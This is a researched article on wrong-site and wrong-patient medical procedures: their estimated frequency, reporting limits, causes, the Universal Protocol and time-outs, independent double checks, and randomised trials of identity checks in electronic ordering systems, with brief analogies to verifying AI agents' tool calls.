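They also suspect a "culture of low expectations". A nurse who often meets patients who don't know what their doctors have planned will take an objection like Morris's as another case of poor communication. Because that explanation is presumably right most of the time, it is hard to give up when it is wrong.

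The checks on Morris were not independent, because most of the people who could have stopped the procedure relied on someone else having identified her. The hospital therefore did not have 17 separate safeguards that all happened to fail, as readers might infer from the number 17. Five independent checks that each missed one error in ten would together miss only one in 100,000. Adding another person who relied on the same assumption would have improved the odds very little.

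Chassin and Becher analyzed the case knowing its outcome, and they acknowledge that hindsight can exaggerate what people should have noticed. One case also can't show how often such a chain of events occurs, and in 2002 they could not find any published study or case report on invasive procedures done to the wrong patient.

### How rare it is

Kwaan and colleagues published the most familiar estimate in 2006, one wrong-site operation in every 112,994. They analysed nearly 3 million operations from 1985 to 2004, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Incidence, patterns, and prevention of wrong-site surgery* (2008), a summary from a US government agency. The cases came from a large malpractice insurer, and the rate excludes spine operations, according to Relias Media's *Wrong-site surgeries seen as rare, preventable*. These figures imply only about 25 cases, and they cover only errors serious enough to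 lead to a lawsuit or a report to a hospital's insurance risk managers. A large hospital might see one such error every five to ten years.

In 2015 Hempel and colleagues reviewed 138 studies of wrong-site surgery, objects left inside patients and surgical fires. They estimated that about 500 wrong-site operations happen each year in the United States, according to The Hospitalist. The median rate was 0.09 per 10,000 procedures, or roughly 1 in 110,000, but estimates ranged from 0 to 3.9 per 10,000. Because the estimates vary so widely, the median's close match with Kwaan's figure is weaker support for either number than it seems.

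The US Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former military personnel, has better data than most. It collects reports from about 130 facilities with surgical programmes, compares two reporting systems every quarter, and knows how many operations its surgeons perform. *Assessment of Incorrect Surgical Procedures Within and Outside the Operating Room* (Neily, Soncrant and colleagues, 2018) reports 172 incorrect procedures among 3.2 million performed in operating rooms from 2010 to 2017. That is about 1 in 19,000, six times Kwaan's rate.

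Definitions explain part of the difference. The Veterans figures include 86 wrong implants, of which 52 were expired lenses. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, does not count these as wrong-site surgery. Excluding all wrong implants and operations at the wrong spinal level leaves 78 operating-room events, or about 1 in 41,000. This is still nearly three times Kwaan's rate, perhaps because staff report errors that never reach an insurer.

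Many of the errors happened outside operating rooms, such as in radiology suites or at the bedside. These accounted for 49% of events in 2001–2006, 50% in 2006–2009 and 38% in 2010–2017, the period shown in the table.

| Type of event, 2010–2017 | In the operating room | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong side | 41 | 49 |
| Wrong site | 25 | 40 |
| Wrong procedure | 8 | 6 |
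| Wrong implant | 79 | 7 |
| Wrong spinal level | 15 | 1 |
| Other | 4 | 0 |

Both wrong-patient events took place outside the operating room, as Morris's did. Neily and colleagues counted procedures only in operating rooms, so they give no rate for other settings. A new reporting rule added many expired lenses to the operating-room total, so the drop to 38% does not show that other settings became safer.

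### What reports can't show

The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025) lists 127 wrong surgeries among the 1,575 serious events that hospitals and other providers reported in 2024. Of the 127, 68% involved the wrong site, 12% the wrong patient, 11% the wrong procedure and 9% the wrong implant. None of the patients died as a result, but 36% suffered severe permanent harm.

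The yearly totals of reported wrong surgeries from 2020 to 2024 were 94, 118, 89, 112 and 127. The rise after 2022 may mean that wrong surgery became more common or that hospitals became more willing to report it. Reporting is mostly voluntary, and there is no matching count of operations from which to calculate a rate. The Joint Commission warns against using the data to draw conclusions about frequency or trends.

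Nobody knows what share of cases the 127 reports cover. *Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Wrong-Site Surgeries* repeats a figure of 2% for serious events in general. If that held for wrong surgery, the reports would represent more than 6,000 cases a year, compared with Hempel's estimate of 500. The 2% figure, Hempel's estimate or both must be badly off for this kind of error.

Chassin and Becher found a clear sign that wrong-patient procedures are under-reported. The Joint Commission's national database held 17 reports from seven years, while New York State alone, where reporting is mandatory, had received 27 in less than four. Mandatory systems miss cases too. In 1999, New York hospitals reported only 16% of the deaths within 48 hours of surgery that they were required to report. *The horror of wrong-site surgery continues* describes two operations at a Nigerian trauma centre that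 nobody officially reported or raised at the regular meeting on complications, and attributes the silence to denial and shame.

Counts also depend on how bad an error must be before anyone records it. *Rates of Serious Surgical Errors in California and Plans to Prevent Recurrence* (Cohen, Lui and colleagues, 2021) used penalties that the state had imposed on hospitals. It found 142 serious surgical errors in eleven years, or 1 in 200,000 operations. Only 22 involved the wrong site, patient or procedure, which is fewer than one in a million operations. That is about a thirtieth of the rate at the veterans' hospitals, and greater care by California's surgeons is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The California count left out errors that never reached the regulator or did not result in a penalty.

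A rule change alone can produce an apparent trend. In 2010 the Veterans Health Administration introduced a new notification process that explicitly covered expired lenses. Its count of wrong implants rose from 16 in the previous study to 86 in the next, and its overall operating-room rate rose from 0.4 to 0.53 per 10,000. From the early 2000s to 2017, the rate of the most serious events fell from 1.74 to 0.47 per 100,000. That decline is more convincing because serious harm is harder to overlook and staff kept reporting near misses. However, local staff rated the severity and may not have done so consistently.

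Bettis, Tran and colleagues (2026) found in *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events* that US malpractice payment reports for treating the wrong body part also fell, by about 3.6% a year from 2004 to 2025. Most of this reflects a general fall in malpractice payments, because the share involving the wrong body part shrank by only about 1% a year. They warn that the data do not measure how often the errors occur. The reports in their study, which also covered objects left inside patients, typically came three years after the mistake.

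Figures from individual states have similar limits:

- In Pennsylvania, where reporting is mandatory, Yonash (2020), in *Wrong-Site Surgery in Pennsylvania During 2015–2019*, counted 368 events at 178 facilities, about 1.4 a week. Yonash (2026) has since extended the study to 2024. In their review of all the state's safety reports for 2025, Kepner and Jones (2026), in *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*, caution that changes from year to year may come from reporting habits.
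- In the Massachusetts Board of Registration in Medicine's *Spotlight on Quality & Patient Safety* (2026), 18% of 186 surgical events in 2025, or about 33, involved the wrong site, side or procedure. The examples include feeding tubes that ended up in a lung, which other registries might class as a complication.
- The Minnesota Department of Health's *Adverse Health Events Chartbook* (2026) lists one death and six serious injuries from procedures on the wrong body part. It covers almost 15 months, because the state was changing its reporting year.

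Comparisons with later years will be harder still, because in January 2026 the Joint Commission adopted a common list of serious events with the National Quality Forum, a body that sets health care standards. The list applies in every setting, including doctors' offices, and staff must report wrong-site surgery even if they catch it early and the patient is unharmed (Jacobs, 2026, *New Sentinel Event Reporting System Advances Surgical Learning, Practice Improvement*). The number of reported cases could therefore rise even if surgery becomes safer.

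### Causes

After a serious event, a hospital usually carries out a root-cause analysis, in which a team works out what happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat. These analyses most often find that staff skipped or rushed checks. Neily and colleagues sorted 507 root causes from 277 events and found that 28% involved a time-out that was incomplete or done incorrectly. The leading factors the Joint Commission reported for 2024 were failure to follow policy, a missing or incomplete time-out, and a lack of shared understanding within the team.

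These labels identify the check that should have caught the error, but not where the wrong target came from. They also lack a comparison with operations that went well. If teams rush many time-outs before those operations too, a rushed time-out explains less about an error than it seems to. Details of particular cases and specialties are more helpful.

The most common wrong-site error is operating on the wrong side, which accounted for 48 of the 86 wrong-site cases reported to the Joint Commission in 2024. A third of those 48 were nerve blocks or injections for pain. A healthy left knee looks much like a right one under a drape, so the surgeon may not notice the mistake until after the cut.

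A surgeon can't identify a vertebra from the outside, so they count from a landmark on an X-ray, and the count can go wrong. *Early vs. Late Unplanned Returns to the Operating Room (URTOR) in Neurosurgery* describes four wrong-level operations at one centre, a rate of 0.24%, or about one in 400. Three of the patients had advanced scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine, and the team believed it had reached different vertebrae depending on whether it counted from the front or the side. The fourth was severely obese, and the X-ray during surgery did not show old fractures that were clear on an earlier scan.

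That is far above any of the general estimates, and surgeons' own accounts also suggest a higher figure. *The 5th anniversary of the "Universal Protocol"* cites a survey in which 35% of neurosurgeons with more than five years' experience said they had operated at the wrong level of the lower back. A quarter of all 138 respondents had at some point made a cut on the wrong side of a head. Surgeons who had made such an error may have been more likely to respond, but even if an error is rare in any one operation, many surgeons can make it at some point in their careers.

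Skin surgeons can have trouble finding the right site when a biopsy wound has healed before the patient returns to have the growth removed. *Advantages of Mohs Surgery in the Treatment of NMSC* notes that patients often can't recall where the biopsy was, and recommends photographing the site at the time of the biopsy.

Staff have more chances to mix up procedures when one patient has several. In a Florida case that The Hospitalist describes, a doctor removed an old stent from a patient's right side and placed the new one on the left. *Sentinel Events in Ophthalmology*, a series of cases from Hong Kong, also found more mistakes when patients had multiple procedures or when something unusual about a patient interrupted the routine.

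Morris was sent to the laboratory partly because of similar names, but patients can be mixed up in other ways. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a woman who came to have a tooth removed and was given a steroid injection in her spine at the surgical centre next door. The doctor who gave the injection had also taken her consent for it. Staff discovered the mistake in the recovery area, when she remarked on how much was involved in having a tooth out.

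### Errors made before the patient arrives

Many wrong operations begin with a mistake in a schedule, an order or a consent form. Yonash's ten-year study found such errors at many Pennsylvania facilities. AHRQ PSNet's *Wrong-Site, Wrong-Procedure, and Wrong-Patient Surgery* (2019) also says that errors may happen well before the patient reaches the operating room, and that many cases would still occur even if everyone fully followed the Universal Protocol.

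Gloystein, Heiges and colleagues (2020), in *Innovative Technology System to Prevent Wrong Site Surgery and Capture Near Misses*, give a rough idea of how common these mistakes are. For 487 orthopaedic operations, surgeons recorded a spoken description of the plan at the first consultation. Any member of staff who later noticed a discrepancy could halt the case, and staff did so 17 times, or in 3% of operations. Five discrepancies were between left and right, and six were in patient details such as date of birth. Clinic schedulers and the nurses who checked patients in caught 12 of the 17.

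Three of the authors hold shares in the company that sells the system, and some of the discrepancies would never have led to a wrong operation. Even so, the 3% discrepancy rate is thousands of times the usual estimates for wrong-site surgery. Paperwork mistakes seem fairly common, and hospitals evidently catch nearly all of them.

One of the 17 was a knee replacement. The surgeon had planned it for the right knee, but by the day of surgery both the schedule and the patient's signed consent form listed the left. The team cancelled the operation because neither matched the recording from the first consultation.

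*Perspectives in Pediatric Ambulatory Anesthesia* describes a four-year-old who was due for surgery on the left side, as the clinic notes and consent form stated. The surgeon marked the right side, and the parents confirmed the mark aloud while the anaesthetist watched. Two checklists did not reveal the mismatch, and the anaesthetist numbed the marked side. The team noticed the error at the final time-out, before the surgeon cut. The hospital found that the error happened because nobody had compared the mark with the consent form.

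In some of the Massachusetts cases, staff had noticed that the consent form, the order and the schedule did not match, but went ahead without fully working out which was right. By then, a correct record and an incorrect one can look equally official, and staff may have to check the original scan or ask the surgeon who examined the patient.

A registry can miss wrong-site surgeries that result from an error in the consent form. Minnesota defines surgery on the wrong body part as surgery that does not match the patient's documented consent. Read literally, that would exclude a surgeon who replaces the left knee because the form wrongly says left. A test that compares an AI agent's final tool call with the agent's own plan can miss the same kind of error. If the agent picked the wrong Alex during its lookup, the call will match the plan even though the email goes to the wrong person.

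## Do site marking, verification and time-outs work?

The pause that saved the four-year-old from surgery on the wrong side is the last step of the Universal Protocol, which the Joint Commission has required of the hospitals it accredits since July 2004. The protocol probably prevents some wrong operations, but no one has a good estimate of how many, because these operations are too rare for an ordinary trial. It is easier to measure how often a team notices an error during a check, and the results so far are poor.

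### The three parts of the protocol

The current rules for hospitals are in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. The Joint Commission's *National Patient Safety Goals* (2025) contain nearly the same rules for outpatient centres and give reasons for them.

| | Verification | Site marking | Time-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Staff chosen by the hospital, with the patient if possible | The practitioner who is accountable for the procedure and will be present, or in limited cases a trainee or assistant who will also be there | Everyone taking part from the start, including the surgeon, anaesthesia staff, nurse and technician |
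| When | From scheduling onwards, often more than once | Before the procedure, with the patient's help if possible | Immediately before the first cut or needle |
| Compared with | Medical history, signed consent form, labelled scans and biopsy reports | No document specified | No document specified; the team must agree on patient, site and procedure |
| On a mismatch | Staff settle it before the procedure starts | No separate rule | Nobody starts until the team has resolved every question |

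Staff must identify the patient by at least two details, such as a name and a record number, but a room number doesn't count. The mark goes at or near the incision and must stay visible after staff clean and drape the skin, so a sticker alone is not enough. On the back, a skin mark shows only the general region, and the surgeon may need X-rays during the operation to find the exact vertebra. Hospitals also need a written alternative procedure for sites they can't mark, such as teeth, and for premature infants, whose skin the ink might permanently tattoo.

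The Joint Commission requires staff to settle discrepancies but doesn't specify how. AHRQ's *Patient Safety and Quality* (2008), a handbook for nurses, points out the same gap in earlier guidelines. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Doing the "Right" Things to Correct Wrong-Site Surgery* (2007) recommends that the surgeon resolve the discrepancy with the agreement of the patient and another member of staff. Rhode Island Hospital has a stricter rule and cancels the operation if the paperwork is not complete 24 hours ahead, according to the Health Research & Educational Trust's *Reducing the Risks of Wrong-Site Surgery* (2014).

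### What each part adds

Verification compares records that different people made at different times. In one Pennsylvania case, the patient, the family and the consent form all indicated the right foot, but films from another hospital were labelled "left". The team X-rayed the ankle in the operating room and found that the other hospital had reversed the markers on its films. Agreement between records means less when one is a copy of another. In the knee replacement that Gloystein and colleagues describe, the schedule and the consent form both wrongly listed the left knee.

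Site marking records the decision on the patient's body while the patient is awake and can object. After that, nobody has to work out which side "left" on a form refers to, which is easy to get wrong when the patient is lying face down. A surgeon can still mark the wrong side, but anyone who later compares the mark with the consent form can see the error.

The time-out brings together people who may each know something the others don't. In the Morris case, if someone had read the full name on the chart aloud to the charge nurse and the attending before the procedure started, they would probably have discovered the mistake an hour earlier.

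### Judging old cases and counting new ones

Kwaan and colleagues, who produced the estimate of one wrong-site operation in 112,994, had medical records for 13 of their 25 cases. They concluded that the protocol might have prevented eight of those 13, according to AHRQ. This is the source of the often-quoted 62%. According to the AHRQ handbook, the error in the other cases began weeks before surgery, for example with a wrong document or a mislabelled scan.

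With only 13 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 86%. The estimate also depends on a judgement about what staff would have noticed, and nearly all the cases date from before the protocol was compulsory. In practice, staff rush or skip some of the checks, so the real benefit could well be lower.

Counts from before and after 2004 don't establish whether the protocol works. Reports in Pennsylvania had not fallen by the end of 2006, but the state's reporting system had started only a month before the protocol became compulsory, so there was no earlier rate for comparison. *Getting surgery right* (2007) counts 427 reports in those 30 months. In 174 of them a procedure had begun, and in 83 the team completed the wrong procedure. *The 5th anniversary of the "Universal Protocol"* notes that a formal time-out failed to prevent the error in 31 of the Pennsylvania cases.

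In Colorado, Stahel and colleagues searched a malpractice insurer's database of doctors' own incident reports and found 107 wrong-site and 25 wrong-patient procedures from January 2002 to June 2008. In *Wrong-site, wrong-patient surgeries persist* (2011), Stahel says he had expected the number to fall to nearly zero after 2004, but "unfortunately that was not the case at all". He doesn't conclude that the protocol fails, because doctors may have become more willing to report incidents.

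The most encouraging trend comes from the veterans' hospitals, where the rate of the most serious events fell by almost three-quarters between the early 2000s and 2017. Their version of the protocol adds a stricter procedure for consent forms and a review of the patient's information and scans by two team members. There was no comparison group, so other changes over those years could explain some or all of the fall.

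In a 2015 review, Hempel and colleagues found 78 evaluations of preventive measures. Only five studies supported the Universal Protocol, and the reviewers rated that support as limited.

### Why a trial would need millions of operations

Suppose that wrong-site surgery occurs at a rate $p$ and a new check halves it. A trial compares operations with and without the check, and its designers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for comparing two rare proportions gives the number of operations needed in each group:

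$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(p + p/2)}{(p/2)^2} \approx \frac{47}{p}$$

At one error in 100,000 operations, the trial would need 4.7 million operations per group, or 9.4 million in total. Its result would depend on about 70 errors, 47 in one group and 23 or 24 in the other. The veterans' hospitals, which perform about 400,000 operations a year, would need more than 23 years to reach 9.4 million.

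The answer depends heavily on the starting rate:

| Starting rate | Total needed to detect a halving |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (close to Hempel's median) | 9.4 million operations |
| 1 in 19,000 (all incorrect procedures in veterans' operating rooms) | 1.8 million operations |
| 4.5 in 10,000 (the highest estimate that Gloystein and colleagues cite) | 210,000 operations |
| 1 in 400 (wrong-level spine surgery at one centre) | 38,000 operations |

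These totals are too low for a realistic trial. A surgical team can't easily change its habits from one patient to the next, so researchers would have to assign whole hospitals to one method or the other. Operations at the same hospital tend to resemble each other, which raises the total needed.

A single hospital can learn almost nothing from its own record about whether a check works. At a rate of one wrong-site case per 100,000 operations, a hospital that performs 20,000 operations a year should expect one case every five years. If it adopts a check that has no effect, it has a 37% chance of seeing no cases in the next five years, and its managers could easily believe that the check worked.

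A cheaper design would compare wrong-site cases with ordinary operations from the same hospitals, which root-cause analyses don't do. In the Colorado study, failure to hold a time-out was a factor in 72% of the wrong-site cases. That would be strong evidence for the time-out if teams skipped it in 10% of other operations, but no evidence if they skipped it in 72%. The comparison might need only about a hundred cases, but it would have to account for emergencies, in which teams may skip the time-out and also face other risks of error.

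In the Joint Commission's own improvement project, eight hospitals and surgical centres looked for weaknesses such as missing documents, inconsistent marks and distracted time-outs, then changed their routines. The Health Research & Educational Trust reports that the share of cases with an identifiable risk fell by 46% in scheduling, 63% in the area where patients wait for surgery and 51% in the operating room. Those are large improvements in how staff work, but it is unknown whether they led to fewer wrong operations, because the project didn't measure those and most of these weaknesses never cause one.

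### The WHO checklist and the Ontario study

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist, launched in 2008, covers the patient's identity as well as matters such as allergies and antibiotics. *The surgical time-out* describes how two professionals confirm the patient's name, the site, the procedure and the consent form before anaesthesia. The team pauses again just before the incision.

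Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist at eight hospitals around the world, with about 7,700 patients. After hospitals introduced it, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared three-month periods before and after its introduction at 101 hospitals in Ontario. Among some 215,000 operations, deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications hardly changed, and neither difference was statistically significant. A later Canadian study of more than 28,000 children also found no difference in complications.

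Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, replied that the Ontario hospitals had probably not really used the checklist, though they reported that they had. This is plausible, given what observers see in operating rooms. If so, requiring a checklist may achieve little unless hospitals do a lot more to get people to use it.

Both studies were too small to show whether checklists prevent wrong-site surgery. At a rate of one in 100,000 operations, the Ontario hospitals would have had about two cases across both periods, and the eight hospitals in the earlier study would have had less than a tenth of a case. A checklist could save many lives by getting antibiotics to patients on time without changing the number of these errors.

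### How often teams notice a planted error

Real errors are rare, so Muensterer, Kreutz and colleagues (2020) created their own for *The timeout procedure in pediatric surgery*. Two senior surgeons at a children's surgery unit in Mainz, Germany, deliberately misstated one detail in each of 120 time-outs, chosen at random from 1,800 over 16 months. The rest of the team didn't know about the study. If nobody objected by the end of the doctors' part of the time-out, the surgeon corrected the detail before going on.

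The researchers had expected teams to catch more than 90% of the errors. The teams caught 65 of the 120, or 54%. They caught 57% of the errors in the details that define the target: 10 of 15 wrong names, 7 of 16 wrong procedures and 9 of 15 wrong sites or sides. They noticed a wrong sex 23 times out of 30 but a wrong age only 9 times out of 30.

Anaesthetists made 64% of the catches, nurses 28%, surgical trainees 6% and medical students 1%. Rank may explain some of this, but anaesthetists also have their own speaking part in the time-out, which gives them a reason to listen. The nurses' turn came after the surgeon had corrected the error, so they might have caught more if the surgeon had waited.

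Only the surgeon's words were wrong in the experiment. The mark, the forms and the patient on the table were all correct, and some people may have noticed the error but dismissed it as a slip of the tongue. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 46% of real errors would reach the patient. Still, the teams went through every item of the time-out in all 120 cases, so a hospital that audited them would have recorded perfect compliance.

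Ordinary time-outs are often less complete. Muensterer and colleagues cite a study of 200 planned operations in which all the participants interacted as they should in only half. They also cite audits that found errors in 40% to 60% of time-outs. In a Chinese survey, *Awareness and implementation of the time-out procedure among surgical teams*, staff scored 76% on a test of what the time-out involves, but they carried it out 45% of the time.

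In a survey of paediatric surgeons that Muensterer and colleagues cite, 94% regularly used a safety checklist, but only 55% thought that a time-out improved safety and 63% would want the checklist used for their own child.

### Checks before nerve blocks

Anaesthetists often numb a limb before the operation by injecting a drug around a nerve. They usually do this before the surgical time-out, so that check comes too late to prevent an injection on the wrong side. The Joint Commission's rules apply to these injections because they cover all invasive procedures. They also require a new time-out when a different person performs the next procedure on the same patient.

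Wrong-site anaesthetic blocks are more common than wrong-site surgery. *Perspectives in Pediatric Ambulatory Anesthesia* reports two wrong-site blocks among 13,895 at one children's centre, or 1.4 per 10,000, and cites other estimates from 0.5 to 5 per 10,000. Yet *A survey of anaesthetic management of regional anaesthesia*, an Australian study of shoulder operations, found that around 15% of the anaesthetists who gave blocks did not routinely review the consent, site and side first.

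Recent work has concentrated on checklists designed for blocks. *Evaluation of the Pediatric Regional Anesthesia Time‐Out Checklist* tested a 14-item list in simulated cases. After training, teams that used it completed more of the items and more often decided correctly whether to go ahead with the block. Because the teams received the training and the list together, the result doesn't show how much the list would help alone. Clemente, Santonastaso and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Consensus-Based Checklist for Regional Anesthesia*, offer another list, based on agreement among experts. A trial would need about 735,000 blocks to show that such a list halves the rate of wrong-site blocks from 1.28 per 10,000.

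### How the checks fail

Teams can hold a time-out without paying attention to it. At the eight sites in the Joint Commission's project, staff rushed, started before everyone was ready, or confirmed the details from memory rather than from the original documents. Stahel says he stops about one time-out in ten and makes the team start again because people aren't listening, and that everyone is listening by the second restart.

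A time-out can also come too early. In one Pennsylvania case, a team completed it before preparing a patient for surgery to treat a blood clot on the left side of the head. Someone then positioned the head with the right side up, and the surgeon cut there. In another case, staff correctly marked a patient for surgery on the right Achilles tendon and a left knuckle joint while the patient lay face up. Turning the patient over hid the marks, and the surgeon performed the procedures "in reverse", presumably each on the wrong side. Both teams checked correctly, but the patient's position changed afterwards, much as a web page can change between an agent's check and its click.

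If the original record is wrong, careful checking can make matters worse by giving everyone more confidence in it. A Pennsylvania doctor mistakenly told a nurse, "We're doing the right side," and the nurse completed the consent form to match. The form looked like a second source but only repeated the doctor's mistake. The team held its time-out, and the doctor gave the injection on the right. The doctor realised only afterwards that the pain was worse on the left, the side originally intended.

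Marks can be ambiguous. An "X" can mean "cut here" or "not here", and according to AHRQ PSNet, some staff in the United Kingdom were unsure which a mark meant. Some early schemes made this worse by having people write "no" on the healthy side. When researchers asked patients to do this before foot and ankle surgery, only 60% marked the correct foot. *The 5th anniversary of the "Universal Protocol"* recommends "yes" and the surgeon's initials, unless the initials are N.O., which could be read as "no".

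A missing site mark should stop an operation, but Stahel describes cases in which a surgeon assumed the mark had rubbed off and amputated the wrong limb. Permanent ink helps because it makes that assumption less plausible.

Finally, people who notice something may not speak up. After a lecture, a surgeon told Stahel privately about nearly operating on the wrong leg. Nine people were present at the time-out and none raised a concern. It is unclear from the story how many of them had noticed the error. That matters because encouraging junior staff to speak up helps only those who notice.

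Some hospitals make the time-out harder to skip. At one in Pennsylvania, the person handling the instruments doesn't attach the scalpel blade until the team has finished the time-out. In another case, a surgeon who was supposed to remove a cyst from a patient's wrist began cutting into the palm before the time-out. Withholding the blade would have prevented this, but it would not help a team that recites the words without listening.

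### "Are you Mrs B?" and "Please tell me your name"

The woman who came to have a tooth out and received a spinal injection had said yes three times when staff called her by another patient's name. The doctor greeted her by that patient's first and last name, a nurse later did the same, and then the nurse spelled out the surname. A patient may agree because they are anxious, hard of hearing or used to assuming that staff know best. If the nurse had said "Please tell me your name", the woman would have had to give her own name, which would not have matched the one on the schedule.

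The Joint Commission's rules require two identifiers but don't say that the patient should state them. An open question takes no more time than a leading one, and it gets information that the staff member hasn't just provided.

The record staff check an answer against matters as much as how they ask the question. *Are You Mrs. A?* (Adelman, 2013) describes a hospital patient, Mr A, who died during the night. The intern, a junior doctor, went to call Mr A's wife. The clerk usually left the death certificate next to the dead patient's chart, but this time the chart beside it belonged to Mr B, who was alive. The intern took the phone number from that chart and told Mrs B that her husband had died. He discovered the mistake when he turned to the death certificate, and called Mrs B back about 20 minutes after the first call, but she had already told her children.

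Adelman doesn't record what the intern asked when Mrs B answered. "Are you Mrs B?" would have been useless, because she was. "Please tell me your name" would have been better only if he compared her answer with something other than the chart in his hand, which her name would have matched. If he had known the dead man's name from the bedside or read it on a wristband, her answer would have stopped him before he gave the news. In this case even the leading question "Are you Mrs A?" would probably have worked, because it used the right patient's name.

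### What makes a check independent

As the Morris case showed, a second check adds little if it relies on the first. If two checks each miss 40% of errors, as the teams in Mainz did for a wrong site or side, 16% get past both when the misses are unrelated, but 40% do when the second person simply accepts the first one's answer. The chance that both fail is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first missed}),$$

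and adding a second person helps only to the extent that the last term is below one.

Nurses' double checks of medicines suggest that the last term is often high. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Westbrook and colleagues observed that nurses did more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, the second nurse had already seen or heard the first nurse's answer, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. One nurse in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* explained why repeating checks seemed pointless: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

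Staff can also look at the right detail and still miss the error. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, all 29 errors that staff could still have caught at the double check reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses had discussed the step that was wrong and failed to see the problem. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, 60% of staff noticed that the name on the patient's wristband differed from the name in the record.

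A second checker who works from the original order before hearing the first checker's answer can catch a misread word or a lapse of attention. This check won't reveal an error in the order itself, because two people who separately read "left" on a wrong consent form will both say "left". To catch that, one of them has to use a source that wasn't derived from the order, such as the scan, the surgeon's first notes or the patient's own account. If the form is wrong, having one nurse ask the patient an open question and compare the answer with the scan gives more protection than collecting twenty signatures on the form.

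The same distinction applies when one AI model checks another. Suppose an agent has chosen Alex Kumar's address and sends a second model only the message "I'm sending this to Alex, as the user asked." The second model has no basis for objecting. If it instead receives the user's original instruction and searches the address book itself, it can find both Alexes and detect that the choice was a guess. But two copies of the same model may both tend to pick the first match, so the second may repeat the error even after doing its own search.

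## Randomised trials of identity checks in electronic patient records

Wrong-site operations are too rare for an ordinary trial, but researchers have run large trials on a similar error in electronic patient records. To order a drug, a blood test or a scan, a clinician opens the patient's record, fills in the order and submits it. If another patient's record is open, the clinician places a sensible order for the wrong patient.

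An order placed for the wrong patient is the closest human parallel to an agent's wrong tool call. The ordering software receives a valid operation and a valid patient number, so it can't detect that the clinician meant a different patient, just as Railway's server couldn't detect that an agent meant to delete a test volume.

These errors are also common. In one year at Montefiore Medical Center in New York, about 58 of every 100,000 orders were placed for the wrong patient, according to the National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 2723*. By the formula used earlier for surgery, a trial would need about 160,000 orders in total to detect a check that halves this rate, compared with 9.4 million operations for a surgical trial. Montefiore's clinicians placed that many orders in about a week. A real trial would need more orders, because one clinician's orders tend to resemble each other.

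### Orders withdrawn and re-entered

Researchers count these errors with a measure called retract-and-reorder. A program searches the order log for cases where a clinician places an order, cancels it within 10 minutes, and places the same order for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. Before this measure existed, hospitals relied on staff to report their own mistakes. One analysis of voluntary reports found an average of nine wrong-patient orders per hospital over seven months. The log search found 5,246 in a year at Montefiore's four hospitals.

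Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, tested the measure by having interviewers phone clinicians soon after 223 of the events it flagged, while the clinicians could still remember what had happened. They confirmed 170 (76%) as wrong-patient orders. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, note that a false alarm can occur when a clinician cancels a duplicate order and then happens to order the same thing for another patient.

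The measure counts only errors that the clinician noticed and corrected within minutes, so it misses wrong-patient orders that nobody notices or that a pharmacist cancels an hour later. It also can't detect a mistake made at the reception desk. Green and Adelman (2016), in *New Patient Mistakenly Checked in as Another*, describe a 55-year-old man whose new doctor already had a patient with the same name and age. The receptionist checked him in under the other man's record. The doctor ordered a cholesterol test in that record, and the results went to the other man, who phoned to say he hadn't had a blood test.

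Nobody knows what share of wrong-patient orders the measure detects. Suppose clinicians make these errors at a rate $e$ and correct a share $d$ of them in time. Ignoring false alarms, the measured rate is $e \times d$. A check that halves $e$ halves the measured rate only if $d$ stays the same. If clinicians trusted the check and stopped rechecking their orders, $d$ would fall and the check would seem more effective than it was.

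A member of the National Quality Forum's review committee doubted the link to patient harm for a related reason: these errors are, by definition, ones that someone caught. Spector and colleagues reply that near misses follow the same causal path as harmful errors and are up to 100 times as frequent. A shared path is plausible for how an error starts, but less convincing for whether the clinician notices it, which separates near misses from harmful errors.

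### Clicking and retyping

Adelman and colleagues then ran a randomised trial from December 2010 to June 2011, with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 order sessions, each a series of orders that one clinician placed for one patient. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one group saw a box with the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen, and had to click once to continue. Another group had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before the order screen would open. A control group used the software as it was.

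The click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and retyping reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). The effects on actual errors may be somewhat larger. If about a quarter of the counted events are false alarms that neither check affects, a 40% fall in the count means that actual errors fell by about half.

Both checks used nearly the same facts, so the difference probably lies in what the clinician had to do with them. A clinician can click without reading, but has to recall or look up the initials to type them. Recalling the initials of the patient they have just seen will expose a wrong record, unless the two patients share initials. But the check always passes if they copy the initials from the top of the open record, which may explain some of the errors that remained.

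Retyping also fails when the patients share the details being retyped. The two 55-year-old men had the same initials, sex and age, so the screen in this trial would have accepted either one, even though their dates of birth were different. Sex is a weak detail to ask for because clinicians in emergency departments are more likely to mix up two patients of the same sex, according to PSNet's *Risk factors for wrong-patient medication orders in the emergency department* (2024).

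### A forced delay

Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, tested a dialog meant to make a simple identity confirmation harder to skip. It appeared at the start of every order session in five emergency departments, and clinicians could confirm the patient's identity only after 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell immediately by 30% (from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders, according to NEJM Journal Watch) and were still 24.8% below the starting rate after two years.

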